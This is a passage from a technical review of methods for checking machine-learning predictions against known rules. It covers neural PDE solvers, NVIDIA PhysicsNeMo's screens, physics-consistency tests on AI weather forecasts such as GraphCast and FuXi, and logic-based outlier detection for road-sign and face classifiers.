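Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, combine the errors in the equation, the boundary conditions and the initial condition into one guarantee of accuracy. The zero field would not pass as accurate because its initial error is large. They also prove that predictions approach the true solution as the residual vanishes, provided the predictions stay within a compact set. Roughly, this condition stops the predictions from becoming ever steeper or more jagged as the residual shrinks.

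Most of the bounds derived so far are for linear equations, but the Navier–Stokes equations are nonlinear. Turbulent flow also amplifies small disturbances, much as u′ = u does, so even a valid bound may soon become too wide to be useful. For fluids and plasmas, where surrogates are attractive, engineers must therefore rely mostly on the residual itself.

### Soft checksums

When no convenient equation constrains a surrogate's outputs, developers can invent one. Lauer, Blake and Freund (2024), in *Soft Checksums to Flag Untrustworthy Machine Learning Surrogate Predictions*, borrowed the idea from data transmission, where a sender adds a few digits calculated from the message so that the receiver can detect errors. They tested it on a surrogate for an atomic-physics program that takes up 10% to 90% of the running time of some fusion simulations. The network receives 87 numbers, including electron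 density and temperature, and predicts how strongly the material absorbs radiation at 85 frequencies.

The researchers added one more output and trained it to match a function of the other 85, such as their sum. If the 85 outputs add up to 14 and the extra output is 11, at least one of the 86 numbers must be wrong. The extra output usually matches the function closely on familiar inputs, but training doesn't ensure that they match on unfamiliar ones. The check needs only one run of the network, so it adds almost no computation.

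Lauer and colleagues set the threshold so that 99% of familiar cases passed, then measured the share of unfamiliar cases that also passed, which ranged from 13.64% in the worst version to 1.64% in the best. The best version used a sine function of the sum, and its training rewarded disagreement between outputs on random inputs outside the range of the training data. Surprisingly, adding a training term meant to make the outputs agree on familiar inputs let more unfamiliar cases pass.

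The evidence for soft checksums is still thin. It comes from one dataset, which the researchers split into familiar and unfamiliar cases with an arbitrary line across density and temperature. They chose the settings using the same unfamiliar cases on which they reported results, and they didn't compare the method with other detectors. The random training inputs all came from outside the data's outer limits, so they don't represent gaps within those limits.

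A large equation residual shows, for example, where a fluid gains or loses mass, which gives an engineer something to investigate. The sum of 85 absorption values has no physical meaning of this kind. Lauer and colleagues suggest using a real conserved quantity where there is one, such as total mass in a chemical reaction, which would make the soft checksum a physical check again.

### Checks in NVIDIA's PhysicsNeMo

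PhysicsNeMo, NVIDIA's software for building neural surrogates, already includes several of these checks, though as of 2026 NVIDIA still labels many of them experimental. NVIDIA's *Guardrails* describes a screen for three-dimensional shapes, such as car bodies, that runs before the network makes a prediction. The screen reduces each shape to 22 numbers, including its position, dimensions and surface area, and compares them with those of the training shapes. In the example settings, it warns about a shape more unusual than 99% of the training shapes and rejects one more unusual than 99.9%. The numbers depend on scale by design, so the screen can catch a car entered in millimetres instead of metres.

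Engineers can adapt a sample program that measures two residuals in a predicted airflow. One tests whether as much air leaves each small region as enters it, and the other tests whether momentum balances. Similar balances apply to the air in a weather forecast. NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification* warns that a high residual makes a prediction suspect, but a low one doesn't show that the prediction is right. The solver data used for training can also have residuals, which makes a prediction's residuals harder to interpret.

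PhysicsNeMo therefore also provides ways to estimate a network's uncertainty. A Gaussian process compares the network's internal features for a new input with stored reference points, and the uncertainty grows with the distance from them. NVIDIA trained one on cars with sloping fastback roofs and tested it on two other body styles. The uncertainty stayed close to its usual level for a notchback, the more similar shape, and was highest around the extended roof and tailgate of an estate car. This shows that the method can pick out the unfamiliar part of a shape, but doesn't establish that the largest errors are there.

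Ensembles have no such measure of distance, so their members can make similar predictions for an input unlike any in their training data. NVIDIA suggests comparing how much the uncertainty and the error grow under new conditions. If the error grows 30-fold and the uncertainty only threefold, the ratio of uncertainty growth to error growth is 0.1, and error bars that were accurate under familiar conditions are now far too short. Rescaling them on familiar data can't fix this, because it multiplies the uncertainties under both conditions by the same factor.

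The uncertainty of a single figure computed from many points, such as a car's drag, depends on how the errors at those points are related. If the errors at 10,000 points are independent and each is typically 1 unit, they largely cancel, and the error of the average is only about 0.01, compared with about 1 if they all have the same sign. Errors at neighbouring points on a car tend to have the same sign, so NVIDIA warns that treating them as independent gives an interval that is too narrow. It offers a separate Gaussian process that predicts the uncertainty of the single figure directly.

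PhysicsNeMo's uncertainty tools don't include conformal prediction, so engineers who want thresholds like those of Gopakumar and colleagues have to add it themselves. They also have to make sure that the existing tools are running properly. One of these, dropout, repeats a prediction 20 to 30 times with random parts of the network switched off to measure how much the answers vary. The normal setting for making predictions disables dropout. If an engineer forgets to turn it back on, all the answers are identical, and the software reports an uncertainty of exactly zero without any error message. A rule that the reported uncertainty must be greater than zero would catch the mistake.

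## AI weather forecasts checked against the physics of the atmosphere

Engineers can check a neural simulator by putting its output into the equation it imitates, but they can rarely do this with an AI weather forecast, because the forecast leaves out much of what the equations need. Many archived forecasts contain no rainfall, evaporation or vertical air movement. Successive frames are usually six hours apart, and air moving at 20 metres per second travels 432 km in that time, so the difference between two frames is a poor estimate of any rate of change. Engineers can still test whether certain global totals stay constant, and whether the wind, temperature and pressure predicted for the same moment are physically consistent with each other.

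Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physical simulation. A model predicts the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then uses that prediction as its next input. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source program that runs nine tests on such forecasts, and applies it to one ten-day forecast for each day of 2020. The tests took at most about four minutes per forecast on a 16-core processor, fast enough to run before a forecast goes out.

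### Two totals and two balances

Over ten days, practically no dry air enters or leaves the atmosphere. Surface pressure reflects the weight of the air above, so the total mass of dry air is

*M* = Σ *A*(*p*/*g* − *W*)

where Σ is the sum over all grid cells, *A* is a cell's area, *p* its surface pressure, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *W* the mass of water vapour above each square metre. A pressure of 100,000 pascals means about 10,200 kg of air above each square metre, of which water vapour might account for 25 kg. The program fits a straight line to *M* over the course of the forecast, and its slope should be close to zero.

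The second total is energy:

*E* = (1/*g*) Σ *A* ∫ (*cT* + Φₛ + *Lq* + (*u*² + *v*²)/2) d*p*

The four terms are heat (*T* is temperature), gravitational energy, the energy stored in water vapour (*q* is humidity) and the energy of the wind, whose eastward and northward speeds are *u* and *v*. The total changes because sunlight adds energy and the Earth radiates it away. The archived forecasts don't record those flows, so the program subtracts the trend in ERA5 over the same ten days. A run-time version couldn't do this, because the ERA5 data for those days wouldn't exist yet. It would have to use a typical trend for the season, which would make it less sensitive.

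Geostrophic balance relates the wind to differences in pressure. Away from the equator, the Earth's rotation deflects moving air until it flows roughly along lines of equal pressure, at a speed of

*V* = (1/*f*) × (slope of Φ)

Here Φ, the geopotential, is gravity multiplied by the height of a surface of constant pressure, and *f* depends on latitude. At 45 degrees, a fall in Φ of 1,000 m²/s² over 500 km implies a wind of about 19 m/s. A forecast with that slope but a wind of only 5 m/s is suspect. The program leaves out the region within 10 degrees of the equator, where *f* is too small for the balance to hold.

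Hydrostatic balance relates the thickness of a layer of air to its temperature, since warm air takes up more room. For the layer between pressures of 850 and 500 hectopascals (hPa),

Φ₅₀₀ − Φ₈₅₀ = *RT* ln(850/500)

where *R* is 287 and *T* is the layer's mean temperature in kelvins, adjusted for moisture. At 270 K the layer is about 4.2 km thick. Each extra degree adds 152 m²/s² to the difference in geopotential, or 15.5 metres, so a forecast that warms the layer without thickening it fails the test.

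Both balances are approximations, and real storms depart from them. The program therefore measures the average imbalance in the forecast and subtracts the imbalance in ERA5. The difference, called the excess imbalance, should be close to zero.

### Results for five models

Kasteleyn and colleagues tested three purely learned models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi), along with NeuralGCM, which combines neural networks with a conventional solver, and HRES, the physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF. The table gives drifts over the full ten days and all other results at day ten. The last column gives roughly the size of the smallest weather feature that keeps at least half its wind energy.

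| Model | Drift in dry air (% per day) | Drift in energy (% per day) | Excess geostrophic imbalance (m/s) | Excess hydrostatic imbalance (m²/s²) | Smallest feature kept (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | +0.0003 | −0.0101 | 0.17 | −1.67 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.0175 | 1.76 | −12.26 | 505 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | −0.0023 | 2.08 | −19.45 | 1,127 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.0029 | −0.50 | −11.92 | 315 |
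| FuXi | not tested | not tested | 28.79 | −33.63 | 3,128 |

FuXi's winds became increasingly inconsistent with its pressure field. Its excess imbalance was 4.90 m/s after 12 hours, 16.65 m/s after five days and 28.79 m/s, or more than 100 km/h, at the end. On these averages, any threshold between 2.1 and 4.9 m/s would have flagged FuXi from the start and passed all the other models throughout.

The totals separate the models much less clearly. GraphCast's loss of dry air lowers the average surface pressure by only 0.3 hPa in ten days, which is trivial compared with the tens of hPa in an ordinary depression. But at that rate no atmosphere would be left after 88 years, so the loss matters for climate simulations. HRES, the trusted conventional model, lost energy more than four times as fast as GraphCast, so an energy limit strict enough to reject GraphCast would also reject HRES. Kasteleyn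 and colleagues expected some energy loss, because the developers of operational models care mainly about accuracy over days.

These learned models date from 2022 to 2024, and several newer ones produce an ensemble of possible forecasts instead of a single one. There are still few physical tests of these ensemble models. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) found that FourCastNet 3, an ensemble model from NVIDIA, gains energy, while most models trained to minimise squared error lose it. If other ensemble models also gain energy, a check tuned to the older models would test for drift in the wrong direction.

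### Obeying an approximate law too well

Every model in the table has a negative excess hydrostatic imbalance, so thickness and temperature agree better in the forecasts than in ERA5. For the purely learned models, the gap widens as the forecast goes on. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute this to blurring.

Training on squared error favors blurry forecasts. Suppose a storm will bring winds 20 m/s above normal to either town A or town B, with equal probability. A forecast that picks A has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 20² + 20² = 800 if it is wrong, because it is then wrong in both towns. Its average error is 400. A forecast of 10 m/s above normal in both towns always has an error of 10² + 10² = 200, so the model learns to predict two half-strength storms, although that outcome never occurs. Blurring also removes the fine irregularities that upset the balances in real data, so the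 imbalance shrinks as the forecast becomes less realistic.

*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) supports this explanation for geostrophic balance. GraphCast and two other models, Aurora and ArchesWeather, looked closer to balance than ERA5 at most heights, but smoothing ERA5 to match their level of detail removed most of the difference.

An alarm that fires only when hydrostatic imbalance is too large would have missed the problem with FuXi. By day ten, FuXi had the lowest imbalance of all the models, even though its winds were no longer consistent with its pressure field. A better check has both an upper and a lower limit. Falling below the lower limit still can't prove that a forecast is blurred. NeuralGCM kept all the detail its coarser grid allows, yet its imbalance was about the same as Pangu-Weather's, presumably because its solver has hydrostatic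 balance built in.

These corrections make the check partly a measure of how closely a forecast resembles a dataset, which is what explicit checks were supposed to improve on. Physics supplies the equation, but the normal amount of imbalance has to be estimated from past data, and ERA5's own hydrostatic imbalance comes mostly from how its makers interpolated between levels and blended in observations. The choice of reference dataset can even reverse a ranking. In a test of how temperature falls with height, Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM seemed to beat HRES when judged against ERA5, but HRES did better when judged against ECMWF's own operational analysis.

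### Violations are weak evidence of a bad forecast

Kasteleyn and colleagues tested whether a forecaster could use Pangu-Weather's violations of atmospheric physics to tell when a day's forecast is worse than usual. They computed the rank correlation between the daily violations and the ordinary forecast errors, which is 1 if the days with the largest violations are also the days with the largest errors, and 0 if there is no such tendency. For geostrophic imbalance, the correlation was about 0.05 at 12 hours and at most 0.25 at ten days. For hydrostatic imbalance, it never exceeded 0.12. The highest correlation, 0.49, was between a test of how wind energy is divided among large and small features and the error in temperature five days ahead.

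The researchers welcome these low figures as evidence that the tests measure something that error scores don't. But the figures also mean that an alarm on geostrophic imbalance would do little to identify the days when Pangu-Weather's forecasts are poor. The comparison covers only one model in one year, and because it uses global averages, it could miss a violation over Japan that coincides with a large error there.

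A map of violations might reveal such links. Mahapatra and Raj (2026), in *PhysXAI*, propose a network that would turn several kinds of physical residual into a warning score, a map of where the violation occurs and a label for the law violated. The proposal is only theoretical. The article includes performance figures, but they aren't evidence, because its checklist lists results as still "to be generated" and its conclusion describes the evaluation as planned.

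One of the theory's proofs assumes that the true atmosphere has zero residual, which is false for geostrophic balance because the real atmosphere only approximately satisfies it. Mahapatra and Raj count a forecast as a "physical hallucination" if it has a high residual but a below-average error, or an extreme residual whatever its error. By design, this definition excludes forecasts that are wrong but physically consistent, which may be the most dangerous.

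### Cyclones that are too weak but physically coherent

To study tropical cyclones stronger than any in a model's training data, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a version of FourCastNet, an earlier NVIDIA model, without storms in the three strongest categories (3 to 5). According to *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret, 2026), this version could not forecast Category 5 storms and predicted mild conditions instead.

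A forecast that makes a storm too weak can still satisfy every law in the table, because a shallower low with gentler winds is physically possible. It may even score better on the geostrophic test than an accurate forecast. Close to the centre of a cyclone, air moves in a tight circle, and part of the pressure difference goes into bending its path. The formula for geostrophic wind ignores this and overestimates the speed by *V*²/(*fr*), where *r* is the distance from the centre. At 20 degrees latitude and 50 km from the centre, a real wind of 50 m/s gives a mismatch of about 1,000 m/s. If the forecast halves the wind to 25 m/s, the mismatch falls to about 250 m/s, so the worse forecast looks much closer to balance. Neither mismatch would stand out in a global average.

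Current models show a milder form of the same pattern. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested ensemble models on 178 cyclones of at least hurricane strength. Google DeepMind's FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025, and its sister model GenCast did so for 78%. Both learned models predicted peak winds that were too weak, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Yet both reproduced the relationship between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure once the researchers removed the overall difference in intensity.

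FGN's result is more surprising because its training scored each variable and place separately and never directly rewarded a match between wind and pressure. The results show that a model can learn this physical relationship and still get a storm's strength wrong. ERA5 itself underestimates the winds in cyclones, so a monitor calibrated on it would treat storms that are too weak as normal. The results for these storms don't overturn those of Sun and colleagues, because the storms weren't chosen for being unprecedented.

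### A learned detector for impossible inputs

Tsakonas and colleagues built a detector for tampered inputs that needs no explicit physical law. Their model forecasts a map of surface temperature six hours ahead by gradually transforming random noise into the map. They trained it to take a nearly direct route when the input is valid and a crooked one when someone has tampered with it, so a crooked route signals tampering. They tested the detector by inserting artificial hotspots into historically cold regions.

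The detector separated altered maps from real ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.991, where 0.5 is chance. Applying the same measure to an ordinary model of this type gave 0.599, and using disagreement among three such models gave 0.863. With a threshold meant to reject 5% of valid maps, the detector missed only 1.6% of the hotspots. Its forecasts on valid maps were almost as accurate as the ordinary model's.

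The test doesn't establish Tsakonas and colleagues' claim that the network learns to verify physical validity. A hotspot in Siberia in January is unusual as well as physically implausible, so the network may have learned only to detect unusual inputs. That could be an advantage for Category 5 storms, because forecasters would want to know when an input is unlike the training data, whether or not it breaks a physical law, but nobody has yet shown that this detector would flag such a storm.

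### Correcting one variable to see whether the others follow

A model might produce balanced fields by copying patterns, without having learned how one variable depends on another. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) tested for this in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*. They let four models run freely for 30 days, by which time the forecasts had drifted far from the real weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced only the predicted temperatures with the true ones every six hours. If a model has learned hydrostatic balance, correct temperatures should lead to correct layer thicknesses, which should in turn improve the winds.

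Correct temperatures reduced Aurora's error in geopotential by 66% to 82%, depending on latitude. The reductions were 41% to 68% for Prithvi WxC and 19% to 40% for FourCastNet V2. GraphCast's error grew at three of the four latitudes tested, by as much as 162% at 14 degrees north. When the researchers replaced GraphCast's temperatures at all 37 levels, the model became unstable and predicted a wind of 1,895 m/s high above the South Pole. It recovered when they left the top 11 levels unchanged.

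These measurements come from one run per model and setting, all with the same starting date, so small differences between models mean little. The conditions were also far outside normal use. In the balance tests, GraphCast's winds stayed fairly close to geostrophic balance over ten-day forecasts, but in these runs it often failed to pass a correction from one variable to another. Balanced output is therefore weak evidence that a model will respond sensibly when its input changes in an unfamiliar way.

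### Making the forecast comply

Developers can also force a forecast to obey a physical law, for example by building the law into the model, as NeuralGCM does with its solver. Kasteleyn and colleagues also cite Sha and colleagues (2025), whose conservation schemes limit long-term drift in mass and energy, and Subramaniam and colleagues (2025), who imposed hydrostatic balance on a learned model.

NeuralGCM's forecasts kept the same level of detail from the first day to the tenth, while the smallest features in GraphCast's forecasts grew from 320 km to 1,127 km. But NeuralGCM takes about six times as much computation to train as GraphCast or Pangu-Weather.

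NeuralGCM's near-perfect score for dry air is less impressive than it looks. The archive had no surface pressure for NeuralGCM, so Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's, and most of the dry-air total comes from that pressure. The same substitution made little difference for HRES. But HRES already conserves dry air well, so this test can't show whether the substitution would hide another model's failure to conserve it.

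The simplest correction rescales the output. Suppose the average surface pressure should be 1,000 hPa, but a model's forecast is 5 hPa too high over 4% of the globe and correct elsewhere. The global average is then 1,000.2 hPa, or 0.02% too high. Dividing every value by 1.0002 restores the correct average. However, the pressure in the original area of error is still 4.8 hPa too high, and the pressure everywhere else is now 0.2 hPa too low. The forecast has hardly improved, yet it would now pass a check on the total mass of dry air.

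Like trimming the infection forecast from 104% to 100%, this correction removes the evidence of an error. In this case the developer can keep that evidence, because the size of the correction, 0.02%, is exactly what the check would have measured. The software can record the size before making the correction and raise an alarm if it is unusually large. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps involves 40 corrections, each of which may be too small to notice, so the record should include their running total.

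This check doesn't work if the model's structure enforces the law. A solver built to conserve mass does so in good and bad forecasts alike, and there is no uncorrected value to record. A model that was only penalized during training for breaking the law does leave a residual, but a small residual is then weaker evidence that the model is within its competence, as it is for physics-informed networks.

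For simulations that run for decades, enforcing conservation is probably worth losing the warning that a violation would give, because even a slow drift in a conserved quantity would eventually ruin them. Over ten days, enforcing the conservation of dry air helps only slightly, and the developer has more reason to leave some laws unenforced and use them as checks. The geostrophic test, for instance, could still expose the false high after the pressure was rescaled by 0.02%, if the model had predicted the high without the winds to match, because the rescaling barely changes the pressure gradient.

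## A road-sign classifier checked against rules about colour and shape

To apply the rule that every stop sign is a red octagon, software first has to decide from a photograph's pixels whether it shows a stop sign, whether the sign is red and whether it has eight sides. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, use neural networks to make these decisions, then check whether the answers are consistent with the rule. A monitor for weather forecasts can skip the first step, because wind and pressure are already numbers that it can put straight into an equation.

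### Three networks and 43 rules

The researchers used a public collection of photographs of 43 kinds of German road sign. One network identifies the kind of sign, another its colour and a third its shape. There is one rule for each kind of sign, such as

class = stop sign → colour = red and shape = octagon

where the arrow means "implies". Traffic regulations fix the colours and shapes, so nobody had to work the rules out from the photographs. The networks can produce 1,720 combinations of answers, of which only 43 obey the rules. The software rejects any image that yields one of the others.

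Kirchheim and colleagues give four examples:

| Image | Class and confidence | Colour and shape | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated picture | Priority road, 100% | Red square | Rejected, because this sign is yellow |
| Real sign, partly hidden | Keep right, 96.35% | Yellow square | Rejected, because this sign is a blue circle |
| Unrelated picture | Priority road, 100% | Yellow square | Passes |
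| Unrelated picture | Keep left, 96.37% | Blue circle | Passes |

An extra network, trained to distinguish road signs from other pictures, caught the third image but not the fourth. Flagging the partly hidden sign counts as a false alarm in tests of out-of-distribution detection, because it is a genuine German sign. But the classifier had misidentified it, so the alarm would be useful to an operator. Guérin and colleagues pointed out this difference between detecting unfamiliar inputs and catching errors.

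### Giving each rule a weight

Strict logic rejects an image for breaking any rule, even a rule with many exceptions. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, use a more flexible method. A Markov logic network gives each rule a weight, so that breaking a rule makes a combination of answers less probable instead of impossible. The probability of a combination *z* is

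P(*z*) = (1/*Z*) exp(Σ *wᵢφᵢ*(*z*))

Here *φᵢ*(*z*) is 1 if the combination obeys rule *i* and 0 if it doesn't, *wᵢ* is that rule's weight, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training chooses the weights that make the answers for familiar images as probable as possible, so a rule that familiar images almost always obey tends to get a large weight.

Since *Z* is the same for every image, the software leaves it out and calculates an outlier score:

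*D* = −Σ *wᵢφᵢ*(*z*)

Suppose the networks identify an image as a stop sign that is red but round. The stop-sign rule has a weight of about 4.89, so breaking it raises the score by that amount. Because e^4.89 is about 133, a round red stop sign is about 133 times less probable under the model than an octagonal one. An engineer can trace the higher score to this rule, which is harder to do with a score calculated from a network's internal features.

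The researchers then multiply *D* by an ordinary statistical detector's estimate of the share of familiar images that would look at least as unusual as this one. Suppose all the weights add up to 10. An ordinary-looking image with a share of 0.6 scores −6 if it obeys every rule and about −3.1 if it breaks the stop-sign rule. An image that obeys every rule but has a share of only 0.05 scores −0.5. Scores closer to zero are more suspicious, so either a broken rule or an unusual appearance can cause an image to be flagged.

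### Results on German road signs

Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested the detectors on images unrelated to road signs, including scenes, plants, animals and random noise. They report two main measures. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, as in the maze-robot tests, but here it measures how well a detector separates outliers from road signs. FPR95 is the share of genuine signs that a detector rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers. The ensemble in the table averages the outlier scores of the networks for class, colour and shape.

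| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules alone | 86.17% | 93.76% |
| Weighted rules alone | 86.16% | 93.76% |
| Ensemble alone | 99.80% | 0.86% |
| Strict rules with ensemble | 99.85% | 0.48% |
| Weighted rules with ensemble | 99.89% | 0.54% |

A strict check gives only two scores, pass and fail. If fewer than 95% of the outliers fail, the only way to catch 95% is to lower the threshold until the detector rejects everything. An FPR95 of 93.76% therefore doesn't mean that most genuine signs break the rules.

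The other figures imply that the rules flag about 72% of outliers and less than 0.5% of genuine signs. For a check with only two possible scores, the AUROC is half of 1 + *c* − *f*, where *c* is the share of outliers that fail and *f* the share of genuine signs that fail. An AUROC of 86.17% therefore puts *c* about 72 percentage points above *f*. When strict rules are combined with the ensemble, the detector rejects every input that breaks a rule, yet it rejects only 0.48% of genuine signs, so *f* can be no higher than that. The check needs little computation and is fairly accurate, but it misses more than a quarter of the outliers.

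The rules are more useful as a second signal. With both detectors set to catch 95% of outliers, the ensemble alone rejects 86 of every 10,000 genuine signs, and adding the weighted rules cuts this to 54. The gain is larger for weaker detectors. For one that compares an image's internal features with the centre of its class, the rules raise the AUROC from 84.13% to 95.04%.

The rules' weights make almost no difference on road signs, because strict logic is good enough when rules have almost no exceptions. Each rule covers one kind of sign, so an image can break only the rule for the class the network assigns it, and genuine signs rarely break it.

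Rules can also make a detector worse. In the 2024 work, Kirchheim and colleagues used eight networks to classify 16 kinds of primate and took their rules from an existing hierarchy of concepts. For example, every gibbon must be an ape, and no ape can be a monkey. Adding these rules to the ensemble lowered its AUROC from 95.89% to 92.19%. Each extra network can introduce another contradiction. If each of the eight were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all eight would be right for only 78% of genuine primates.

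The rules made the system worse at detecting unfamiliar images, but they did pick out many of the classifier's errors. The classifier had misidentified 46.8% of the genuine primate images that the system rejected, compared with 18.6% of all primate images.

### When the networks make the same mistake

The rules rely entirely on learned networks to identify class, colour and shape from pixels. The check only compares the networks' answers with one another, with no independent information about the sign. If the class network mistakes a yellow square for a stop sign while the colour and shape networks are right, the answers conflict, but the image passes if all three networks make matching mistakes.

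Better networks therefore improve the check even when the rules stay the same. Kirchheim and Ortmeier tried four network designs, and the AUROC of the weighted rules alone ranged from 81.9% to 90.3%.

For each kind of sign, only one of 40 combinations of colour and shape is valid. If the networks' outputs for unrelated images were random, about 2.5% of those images would pass the check. About 28% actually pass, so even separately trained networks make related mistakes, as one would expect when they all receive the same picture. For example, a round blue plate resembles a round blue sign in all the features the networks detect.

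Training may link the networks' answers even more closely. The researchers took the colour and shape labels from each sign's class so that they didn't have to label the photographs again. Every stop sign in the training data was therefore labelled "red", and the colour network could have learned to answer "red" whenever it recognised the word STOP. Kirchheim and Ortmeier mention a blue stop sign, which they say many people would immediately find odd. A colour network that had learned this shortcut would label it red, and the sign would pass the check. The test images included no recoloured signs, so the results don't show whether this happens.

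Kirchheim and colleagues suspected in 2024 that networks with shared parts would make correlated errors. The 2025 article tests this by giving all three networks the same encoder, the part that turns an image into internal features. Sharing an encoder saves memory and computation, but it lowered the AUROC of the weighted rules alone from 86.16% to 53.61%, and that of strict rules with the ensemble from 99.85% to 56.96%. Weighted rules with the ensemble still reached 98.88%, but the ensemble did slightly better without them, at 99.14%.

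Shared errors can't explain the whole collapse. Strict rules alone scored 47.69%, which is below chance, so genuine signs must have broken the rules more often than outliers did. Together with the 56.96%, this implies that the share breaking a rule rose from less than 0.5% to roughly 59% for genuine signs and fell from 72% to roughly 55% for outliers. Shared errors would explain the fall for outliers, because matching mistakes let more of them pass, but not why the networks contradicted one another on so many genuine signs. Perhaps the shared version was bad at recognising colour or shape. The experiment shows that the check depends heavily on how engineers build the networks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of shared errors.

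Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of networks that rarely disagree in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*. Using drone images, they tested a combination of two vehicle detectors, one for ordinary colour images and one for infrared, which had been trained on paired images of the same scenes. Each detector missed more than 40% of the vehicles, and 13% to 16% of their detections were wrong. Despite these errors and their different sensors, the detectors almost never assigned different classes to the same vehicle, so a rule against conflicting classes almost never applied. Nor could such a rule reveal a vehicle that both detectors had missed. The combined system did slightly worse than the infrared detector alone.

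### Rules found in photographs of faces

Kirchheim and Ortmeier's second experiment used software to find the rules, because no regulation specifies which features can appear together on a human face. The software searched CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "young", "wearing lipstick" and "no beard". It built 702 candidate rules from 14 of these labels, tried them one at a time, and kept a rule only if adding it raised the AUROC on a validation set by at least one percentage point. The validation set contained faces, with pictures of textures as outliers.

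The search produced five rules:

- everyone is young
- anyone with heavy makeup has grey hair
- anyone wearing lipstick has grey hair
- anyone wearing lipstick has no beard
- anyone who isn't male has no beard

The second and third rules are absurd as descriptions of people, but they can still help to separate faces from textures. A rule can have a negative weight, so that breaking it makes an image less suspicious. A photograph of a young woman with heavy makeup and brown hair breaks the second rule, while a picture of gravel obeys it if the network finds no makeup there. With a negative weight, the rule would count in favour of the woman's photograph, which is presumably why the search kept the rule.

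Strict logic can't use a rule in this way, and its AUROC was 51.06%, barely better than guessing. The weighted rules reached 84.13% alone. Adding them to the ensemble raised its score from 83.43% to 90.42%, but adding them to the best statistical detector raised its score only from 95.12% to 96.01%. These results favour weights for rules with exceptions, but they aren't a fair test of strict logic, because "everyone is young" isn't a rule anyone would sensibly write as strict.

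If they had positive weights, the first rule would also count against older people and the last against women with beards. Kirchheim and Ortmeier use the last rule as an example when they warn that their method can build in discrimination against minorities. They argue that explicit rules at least make such biases easier to find, and that a developer can change a rule's weight by hand. This is an advantage over a bias hidden in a network's internal numbers, provided somebody reads the rules before the system goes into use.

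The rules get harder to read as the list grows. When the researchers removed the minimum improvement requirement, the search kept 40 rules, which overfitted, fitting the validation images better than new ones. Rules from a search that used random noise as outliers made the best statistical detector worse, though most other choices of outliers improved it. A learned rule may be easy to read without recording anything the designers assumed.

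### Rules about a model's own mistakes

Developers can also write or learn rules about how a model tends to fail. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) proposed short checks on a model's output, such as one for objects that flicker in and out of a video. Like the broken tracks in the survey by Rahman and colleagues, a car that disappears for a single frame suggests a missed detection. The check can return true or false for each frame, or count the objects that flicker. Developers can run it while the system operates, or use it to choose which images people should label for further training. It doesn't require a second network, but it can't flag a car that the detector misses in every frame.

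Paulo Shakarian and colleagues have developed a way to learn such rules from a model's past errors. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) describes an error-detection rule as a class plus a warning condition. Its example is a model that labels pictures of cars by make and country. If the model labels a car both "Toyota" and "US", the rule marks "Toyota" as an error.

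Removing the marked labels raises precision, the share of "Toyota" labels that are right, only if the marked labels are wrong more often than "Toyota" labels overall. Suppose the model labels 1,000 cars "Toyota" and is right about 800 of them. The condition applies to 100 of the labels, of which 60 are wrong. Removing all 100 leaves 760 correct labels out of 900, so precision rises from 80% to 84.4%. But the rule also removes 40 correct labels. Removing labels can lower recall, the share of all Toyotas that the model finds, but cannot raise it.

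Correcting the label is harder than detecting the error. If 40 of the 100 cars are Toyotas, 25 are Dodges and the rest are other makes, "Toyota" is wrong for 60 cars but is still the best single guess. Changing every label to "Dodge" would produce 75 errors. Shakarian and colleagues prove that relabelling lowers the precision of the new class if the new labels are right less often than the model's existing labels for that class.

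Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, learned rules for detecting errors in models that give each image both a broad and a specific label. One rule flags the broad label "tank" if the specific label is a vehicle that isn't a tank. The software recovered most of the relationships between labels from the training data, without being given the hierarchy. On images from 50 everyday categories, the rules reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of errors flagged and the share of correct outputs passed) of 84.26%, compared with 72.85% for a neural network trained to predict errors. The rules had the advantage of using answers from additional classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show that rules are better when both methods have the same information.

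Using several models can recover some of the lost recall, because one may recognise an object that another mislabels. Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, trained six detectors on simulated aerial photographs, five for different kinds of bad weather and one for clear conditions. Learned rules removed suspicious labels. Software then chose which detectors to trust for which classes, keeping as many labels as possible while limiting how many objects had conflicting labels. Across 15 tests with mixed weather, this improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 13.6% relative to the best single detector.

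The 2026 work used newer detectors, and a simple vote among them did as well as the rules, with an average F1 of 0.636 compared with 0.632. The rules beat voting only when an attacker made several detectors give the same wrong label. Both scores are probably higher than they would be in practice, because the researchers used the correct answers to remove detections that matched no real object.

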